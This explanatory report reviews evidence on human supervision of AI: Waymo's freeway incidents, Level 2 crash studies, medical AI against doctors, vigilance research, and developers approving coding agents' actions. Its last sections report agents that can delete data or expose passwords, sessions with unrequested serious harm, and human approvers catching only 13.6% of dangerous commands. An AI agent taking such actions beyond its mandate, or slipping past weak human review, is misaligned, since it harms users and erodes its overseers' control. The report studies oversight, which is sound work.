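Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It says the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

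Waymo paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall because its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. Then, in late November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Another software repair is in doubt. On 6 November the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether Waymo had fixed a fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo's original recall filing reported no collisions.

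This is consistent with the crash figures, which cover surface streets and count only actual crashes. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child does not add to the injury rate, even though the same manoeuvre could kill someone. People also pass stopped school buses, and without knowing how often they do, it is hard to say whether Waymo's cars are worse. Unlike human drivers, thousands of Waymo's cars run the same software, so a single fault can recur across the fleet until the company fixes it, and a successful fix improves every car.

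### Remote assistance

Waymo employs human agents whom its driverless cars can contact for more information about a confusing scene. These agents answer requests but do not watch every manoeuvre, so most of the driving is fully delegated. The arrangement resembles selective review and has the same weakness, because the software may never request help if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

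Waymo's record is therefore that of an AI that can get help from people. It is unclear how much those people contribute. The federal crash data do not distinguish between staff who advise a car and staff who control it remotely. They also list all of Waymo's driverless crashes as having no operator, although the company is known to use remote assistance. California has since introduced new standards for remote operations staff and broader reporting requirements, according to Sierra Daily News.

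### Cars that a driver must supervise

The evidence for Level 2 is much less favourable. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, examined police-reported crashes in 17 states involving model-year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. Some of the cars had partial automation, which combines continuous steering with control of speed and following distance. Others had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking or steering correction when the car drifts out of its lane. The study looked at crashes that partial automation might prevent, on the freeways where drivers mostly use it, and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

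Nissan Rogues with partial automation had fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with emergency braking alone, but Cicchino's results suggest that partial automation wasn't the reason. The difference was 26% on freeways and 43% on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. If partial automation were preventing the crashes, the difference should have been smaller or absent on the slower roads.

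Something else about the cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference. Headlights may be one factor, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better ones, and their advantage in avoiding lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark. People who pay extra for the system may also drive differently.

The BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on freeways than those with lane-departure prevention alone, but the result could easily have been due to chance. The confidence interval ran from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more.

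The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an organisation linked to IIHS, studied insurance claims for the same models in 2021 and found similar results. IIHS (2024) reports that claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking, and that adding partial automation brought no further reduction. The BMW system also added no statistically significant benefit. Cicchino also cites a study that found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system.

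These studies could have missed a benefit because they show which cars had the system, but not whether it was on at the time of a crash. In a trial with Volvo's version, drivers used it for an average of 8% to 20% of their freeway miles. If a system halved crashes whenever it was on, but drivers used it for 20% of the distance, crashes would fall by 10% overall. The BMW results are compatible with a benefit of that size, but also with some harm. The cars studied were also old, and newer systems may perform better.

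The evidence does not yet show that a supervised Level 2 system is safer than a person driving with modern crash-avoidance features. In July 2026, IIHS still warned that monotony can make supervisors less attentive and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

### When the machine backs up the person

With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the machine intervenes only when a collision looks imminent. In Cicchino's study, Nissan Rogues with this feature and a collision warning had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on freeways than Rogues with neither. Studies across several manufacturers have found similar reductions.

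With emergency braking, the machine checks the driver. It prevents about half of the relevant crashes, even after counting any that unnecessary braking may cause. It also works on far more journeys than partial automation, because most drivers rarely notice it and leave it on all the time. They have to switch partial automation on and then keep watching it.

Emergency braking also makes any benefit from partial automation harder to show. Nearly all the cars with partial automation already have emergency braking, so steering and speed control add a benefit only if they prevent crashes that emergency braking would not. In 2021, only about 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstate highways.

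### Keeping the driver involved

Level 2 cars vary greatly in how well they monitor their drivers. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In the tests, engineers covered the driver's face or the monitoring camera, looked away from the road, and held a foam block the size of a phone. A BMW system did not react to a covered face or camera, and a Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera, but both detected when the driver's hands were off the wheel.

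IIHS wants two kinds of alert within 10 seconds of a driver losing attention, a third alert or an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds, and a slowdown in any case within 35 seconds. At 70 mph, a car that met this standard could still travel about 300 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35 with nobody checking the system. The Lexus system that earned the acceptable rating responded sooner, with alerts after four seconds and a slowdown after 16.

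Steering design may matter too. Some systems allow shared steering, meaning they stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, while others stop steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 regular users who watched videos of a car passing a pickup truck and trailer. Drivers whose own systems allowed shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would stay hands-free when the truck was close to their lane, and 48% less likely when it was weaving. A system that switches off when the driver steers may discourage people from stepping in. But these were stated intentions, and Ford and Nissan owners, whose systems allow shared steering, may differ from GM and Tesla owners in other ways.

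The ratings and the survey identify weaknesses in supervision that manufacturers could fix, but neither measured crashes, so they don't show how many injuries the fixes would prevent.

### Did removing the supervisor make driving safer?

Driverless Waymos crash much less often than people, while supervised Level 2 cars show no clear advantage. These results do not show that human supervision causes the difference, because almost everything else differs too. Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors and run software designed to do all the driving within a mapped service area. Level 2 systems cannot handle many ordinary situations and would be dangerous with nobody at the wheel. The roads also differ, since Waymo's figures cover surface streets and the Level 2 crash studies concentrate on freeways.

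A fair comparison would run the same car and software on the same roads with and without a supervisor. Waymo uses supervised cars for testing, and Teoh and colleagues found 25 police-reportable crashes involving them. But the company publishes mileage only for driverless trips, so outsiders can't calculate the crash rate for supervised cars.

The IIHS data are weak evidence that trained supervisors help. Across all companies, the automated car struck the other vehicle or person in only one of the 41 police-reportable crashes that happened with a driver in the car and no remote operator involved. Driverless Waymos did so in 11 of 64. Supervisors may be preventing some of the crashes their cars would otherwise cause, which would explain the difference. But the numbers are small, and they cover the kinds of crash that occurred rather than how often crashes happened. Test drivers are also trained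 and paid to watch, unlike most car owners, and an Uber test car with such a driver still killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

The evidence supports the claim that an AI can have far fewer crashes than the average human driver on city streets without anyone supervising each manoeuvre. A good supervisor might still make the same AI safer, especially where its faults are known. California has in effect taken that view of freeways, where Waymo says it will continue testing with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to report their mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

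## What does medicine show about AI alone, doctors with AI and doctors alone?

Medical researchers have given the same cases to an AI alone, to doctors alone and to doctors who could use the AI, a comparison that driving data don't allow. These studies use written cases, so a wrong answer harms nobody. Trials that follow real patients usually compare only two arrangements, and the largest such trial is about reading images.

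| Task | Arrangements compared | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms, finding growths in the bowel | Doctors with AI, doctors alone | Patients, in randomised trials |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | AI alone, against a regulator's standard | Patients |
| Diagnosis | All three | Written or acted cases and hospital records |
| Planning treatment | All three | Written or acted cases |
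| Adjusting insulin doses | AI within set rules, usual care | Patients, in a small randomised trial |

No AI in these studies carried out a physical examination, so if a diagnosis depended on a heart murmur, someone else had to hear it first.

### AI alone against doctors alone

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which works through simulated cases step by step. On very hard cases, it was right 83% of the time and doctors were right 36% of the time, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

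*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. The hard cases are 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases each finding only on request. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper generates a plausible made-up result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

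Another model grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores 4 or 5, which means the patient's treatment would be largely the same. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the model on five, and in four of those they thought the model's grade was too strict.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks the others' work for consistency. By contrast, most medical AI models examine all of a patient's symptoms, test results and scans at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

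One case involved a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and misdiagnosed the patient. With the panel, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything and diagnosed the patient correctly for $795.

The size of MAI-DxO's lead depends on what the doctors were allowed to use. In the 2025 version, 21 general doctors from the United States and Britain worked without search engines, language models or any other outside help, and got 20% of the hard cases right. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors in the *Science* version scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references. Access to references closed nearly a quarter of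 the gap with MAI-DxO. A general doctor would normally refer many such patients to a specialist, but the study did not include specialist teams.

None of the reported groups paired a doctor with MAI-DxO, so the study compares AI alone with doctors alone. It does not show whether a supervising doctor would raise or lower the 83%.

The *New England Journal* cases are published, so the answers might have been in a language model's training data. Nori and colleagues held back 56 recent cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those. A bigger weakness is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure false alarms. A program that flagged a rare disease in every patient might do well on these cases but would be dangerous in a family doctor's clinic. The emergency cases are closer to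 ordinary practice, and on those MAI-DxO's lead shrinks from 47 percentage points to 33.

Google has tested its own diagnostic model, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), in typed consultations with actors playing patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates the results. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025), AMIE's first choice of diagnosis was right in 78% of consultations, compared with 66% for primary care doctors. *Advancing conversational diagnostic AI with multimodal reasoning* (Saab and colleagues, 2026) added skin photographs, heart traces and clinical documents to the consultations. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the right one 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the doctors.

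AMIE also planned treatment better than the doctors did. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin and colleagues, 2026), 95% of its plans after a first visit were appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the doctors' plans. But typed chat suits a language model much better than it suits doctors, who normally see and examine their patients and were not used to working by chat.

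The AI's lead over doctors is smaller on real patients' records than on written cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model on both. On written cases about managing patients, the model scored 89% and doctors scored 34%. On 76 real emergency cases, using only the information available at triage, the model's diagnosis was exactly or nearly right 67.1% of the time and the doctors' 55.3%, a difference of about nine patients. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber et al., 2026) tested an AI agent on emergency cases rebuilt from hospital records. The agent diagnosed 87.8% of them correctly, and doctors diagnosed 78.1% correctly.

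These studies used different models and scoring, so the gaps they found between AI and doctors are only roughly comparable. Puzzles and teaching cases probably exaggerate how much an AI would improve on doctors in an ordinary hospital. But o1 is well behind today's best models. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, recommends using such models as an aid to doctors until researchers have tested them prospectively, on new patients as they arrive.

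Hospitals also can't assume that an AI with a high average diagnostic score rarely makes serious errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists for advice. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and scores on existing AI and medical-knowledge tests predicted a model's safety only moderately well.

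Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, concluded from another study that off-the-shelf language models are "not ready for unsupervised clinical-grade deployment". Succi also said AI cannot currently replicate the art of differential diagnosis, the process of drawing up and narrowing a list of possible diseases. The scores above make that second claim hard to defend. The warning about deployment is stronger, because outscoring doctors on prepared cases does not establish how patients would fare if a model treated them alone.

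Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. The study would use real patients instead of simulated ones, but it would still compare AI alone with doctors alone.

### Doctors with AI against doctors without it

The best evidence from real patients is a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice.

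In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% cut, close to the 44% fall in workload that the trial reported.

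*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the trial's three analyses. In the first, which covered 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, a difference that could just about have been due to chance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the full trial, radiologists with AI found about 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0), and chance was no longer a plausible explanation.

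The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before a woman's next round, or within two years of her last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

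MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the AI arrangement was not much worse than the standard one. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just under the 20% limit, so the AI arrangement passed, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

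Other results favoured the AI group more clearly. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in that group and 73.8% in the other, and it cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer interval cancers that had grown beyond the smallest size category (38 compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues report these differences in interval cancers only descriptively.

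It is less certain how much the extra detection helped the women. The published rates imply that screening found about 74 more cancers in the AI group, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and the women had treatment they didn't need. As Sánchez points out, none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

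MASAI tested a supervised task, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. For most women, it compared two radiologists without AI to one radiologist with it. The AI did not work alone in any group, so the trial cannot show whether the remaining radiologist was needed for the low-risk mammograms. It also cannot separate the benefit of the AI's help with detection from the benefit of having a second radiologist read the riskiest mammograms.

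Results from routine screening are similar. In the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement.

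A hospital can also use the software as an extra reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than two radiologists alone. This arrangement saves less labour than MASAI's, but it keeps the radiologists' first reading independent of the AI's.

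AI also helps doctors during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, as the doctor looks. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In another, by Wang and colleagues, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The gain in the Repici trial was mainly in growths smaller than a centimetre. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer. A before-and-after study, a weaker design than a randomised trial, suggests that doctors who get used to the software may find fewer adenomas without it.

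### Comparing all three arrangements

In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors six written cases based on real patients and let some of the doctors use GPT-4. They also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone. Later studies repeated the three-way comparison with other tasks and models, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists their scores.

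| Study | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Managing patients, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Listing the right diagnosis among ten, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on average, only two points higher than doctors without it, and that difference could easily have been chance. The model alone scored 92%, so a hospital that looked only at that score would have badly overestimated how well its doctors could do with the model.

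The doctors in that trial could consult a chatbot, but nobody showed them its finished diagnosis to approve or reject, so they were not strictly supervising it. A doctor who asked it one narrow question might never have seen the answer that scored 92%. Some of the shortfall may therefore have come from how the doctors used the chatbot, and some from their rejecting good advice.

The next trial had a better result for doctors with AI. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases about what to do next for a patient, such as which treatment to choose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it and almost as well as GPT-4 alone. However, GPT-4 was much weaker at this task, scoring under 44%.

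*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025) tested an early version of AMIE on 302 published cases of the kind that Microsoft later turned into its simulation. Two clinicians read each case. Both could use search engines and standard medical resources, and one could also use AMIE. AMIE raised the doctors' score by about seven points, half of the gap between doctors without it and AMIE alone. The figures imply that in at least seven of every 100 cases, the right diagnosis was on AMIE's list but not on the list of the doctor who could use it.

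Doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of the three studies. This fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found across many fields: adding a person usually lowers performance when the AI is better than the person. The evidence is still limited, because two of the three studies used only five or six cases each, and all of the cases were tidier than a real patient's notes. GPT-4 and the early AMIE are also several generations old, and doctors may have become better at using AI since these studies.

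Training doctors in AI literacy might help, but it doesn't reliably protect patients from the AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors who had received this training.

Google's researchers have tried to improve how doctors supervise AI. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi and colleagues let AMIE question the patient but barred it from giving individual medical advice. It drafted a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a primary care doctor reviewed and edited before anything went to the patient. Under this kind of supervision, the doctor approves each action in advance but does only the last part of the job.

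The researchers tested the arrangement in 60 scenarios with actors. They compared AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who took the patient's history under the same restrictions and also sent their notes to a supervising doctor. AMIE gathered information better, and the final decisions in its cases were better. Reviewing its notes took a doctor less time than a full consultation. But the clinicians were not used to the restrictions, which probably made them perform worse than they would in normal practice.

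Every group had a supervising doctor, so the main comparison concerns who should prepare a case for review. It suggests that AMIE can do this well. It does not show how many errors would reach patients if AMIE sent out its plans without review, which a clinic would need to know before removing the doctor.

### Narrow tasks delegated to AI in patient care

Some medical AI already works on real patients without a doctor checking each result. Diabetes can damage the retina, and detecting the damage early can save a patient's sight. Sánchez reports a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for it with no specialist checking its reading at the time. The software detected 87.2% of the people who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. These results met the standard agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

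At those rates, the software would miss about 13 of every 100 people with the disease and wrongly flag about nine of every 100 without it. That was accurate enough for the regulator, but the figures don't show whether a doctor would have done better on the same patients. The software could be useful where patients would otherwise have no eye screening, even if a specialist were more accurate.

A good result in one trial also does not guarantee good results elsewhere. Sánchez cites a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hospitals had not noticed its poor performance during routine use.

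Dosing has been a promising task to delegate because doctors can set the rules in advance. People with type 2 diabetes who start long-acting insulin often need many small dose changes before their blood sugar is under control. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Nayak et al., 2023) describes a voice assistant that guided those changes at home. The assistant asked patients about their blood sugar and insulin use, then told them what dose to take, following a protocol a clinician had prescribed.

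The trial randomly assigned 32 adults to the voice assistant or to usual care for eight weeks. Blood sugar came under control in 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant and four of the 16 in usual care. The typical patient with the assistant reached the best dose in 15 days, while the typical patient in usual care had not reached it by the end of the trial. Unlike the diagnostic studies, this trial measured a change in patients' health.

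The trial was too small to reveal much about rare dangers. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to kill. Even if none of the 16 patients using the assistant had a serious drop in blood sugar, the true risk of one could plausibly be as high as one in six over eight weeks. Limiting the dose can reduce that risk, but only a much larger trial could measure it.

The benefit may also have come from the frequent contact more than from the AI. Patients in usual care had to wait for a clinic to change their dose, while the assistant could change it between appointments. A nurse who called just as often and followed the same protocol might have done equally well, but would have cost far more per patient.

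## Why do supervisors miss an AI's errors, and what helps?

How many errors a supervisor catches depends on working conditions as well as skill. A doctor who spots a dangerous prescription renewal at the start of a shift may approve a similar one two hours later. Psychologists measured such lapses long before AI, and recent experiments with radiologists, recruiters and software developers show how they affect the supervision of AI.

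### Long watches and rare errors

Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, studied a problem faced by wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in each later half-hour. The decline largely disappeared when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

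The driver of a Level 2 car has a similar job, with long stretches of nothing to do but watch. A doctor who must approve every renewal is busier, but nearly all the renewals are fine, and people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

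A supervisor may catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as those errors become rarer. If 1,000 pictures contained 100 tools, a searcher would miss 16 of them, but if they contained only 10, the searcher would miss 3. The searcher misses fewer tools when they are rare, but is almost twice as likely to miss each one. A better AI can therefore reduce the total number of errors while making its supervisor less useful.

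### When the AI answers first

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers control which of the machine's answers are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

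When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of these mammograms. They would probably have misrated some of them without any suggestion, so the AI's supposed advice did not cause every mistake.

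People may also put in less effort because checking an AI that is usually right rarely turns up an error. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) randomly gave 181 professional recruiters a better or a worse AI to help them assess 44 CVs each. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and followed its recommendations more readily. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI, because the loss of human effort outweighed the gain in the AI's accuracy.

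That does not always happen. In Riedl and Weidmann's experiment, people gained more from a strong language model than from a weak one. But a clinic that upgrades its renewal software cannot assume its doctors will keep checking as carefully as before.

### Loss of practice

A supervisor can also become worse at the task itself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI for detecting adenomas. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

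The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Nobody assigned the patients at random, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop, and the study does not show whether the effect lasts. If the drop is real, a hospital's doctors may find fewer growths when the software breaks down than they did before the hospital bought it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted this kind of problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable. They automate the parts they understand well enough and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong.

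Bainbridge argues that these leftover jobs are the hardest. To take over, an operator needs practised skill and current knowledge of what the process is doing, and automation removes the daily work that provided both. The operator must then act in unusual conditions, which may demand more skill than normal. Bainbridge also cites research like Mackworth's to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch an uneventful display for faults for more than about half an hour.

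Supervision is also difficult when the machine does the job better than the person. The operator then has to judge decisions that the designers automated because they did not trust an operator to make them.

Bainbridge also observed that automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training. The Polish doctors had learned colonoscopy without AI before their skills apparently declined. Doctors who train with AI from the start may never become as skilled as those doctors were before the decline.

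### Checking an agent's code

Many software developers now supervise AI agents. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's programming interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Developers review the code an agent writes, and they may also have to approve commands before the agent runs them.

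In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people with at least basic programming skills could review an agent's code. Each person completed six short tasks with a coding agent and had to run a set of supplied checks before submitting the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

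Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rarely skipped checking altogether, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect.

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
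| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects in different ways. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge could reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error at once, because the total should have been zero.

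Participants were usually confident even when they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's sincere belief that the work is sound is therefore poor evidence that it is.

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The researchers chose defects that would pass the checks, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure is a poor guide to catch rates in everyday work. Mistakes in the code also had no real consequences, and one participant said that higher stakes would have led to more checking.

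Professional developers describe similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the same large technology company. The developers put much of their effort into setting limits and planning with the agent beforehand, and into reviewing the code afterwards, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. Many treated its plan as an accurate record of what it then did. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a rule that would have missed all the silent defects in the experiment.

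The developers took these shortcuts because they found code they had not written harder to understand, there was a lot of it, and each correction could change other parts of the program and require another full review. They also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line that would go into a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. These interviews are good evidence of how developers think about supervision, but they do not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

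### Approving an agent's actions

A supervisor who reads only the finished code can miss errors, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how closely they reviewed seven types of action before approving them. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

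Developers who knew of problems with agents tended to review the agents' actions less carefully. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, also reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

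The developers reported all of this themselves, and approving a routine command quickly can be sensible. The 21% who often gave agents access to passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely are harder to defend.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how often people refuse a dangerous command that appears among routine ones. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

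Anthropic also tested an automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six that the automated check missed. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so human approval would have added about half a percentage point.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing approval requests with the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers guarding their own data might do better. The comparison also leaves out the false override rate, and a check that blocks 89% of dangerous commands is less attractive if it also blocks many safe ones. Even so, the 13.6% catch rate would have to rise a lot before approval became a dependable safeguard.

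Data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm, and the users and tasks in the two groups may have differed.

Users supervise differently as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

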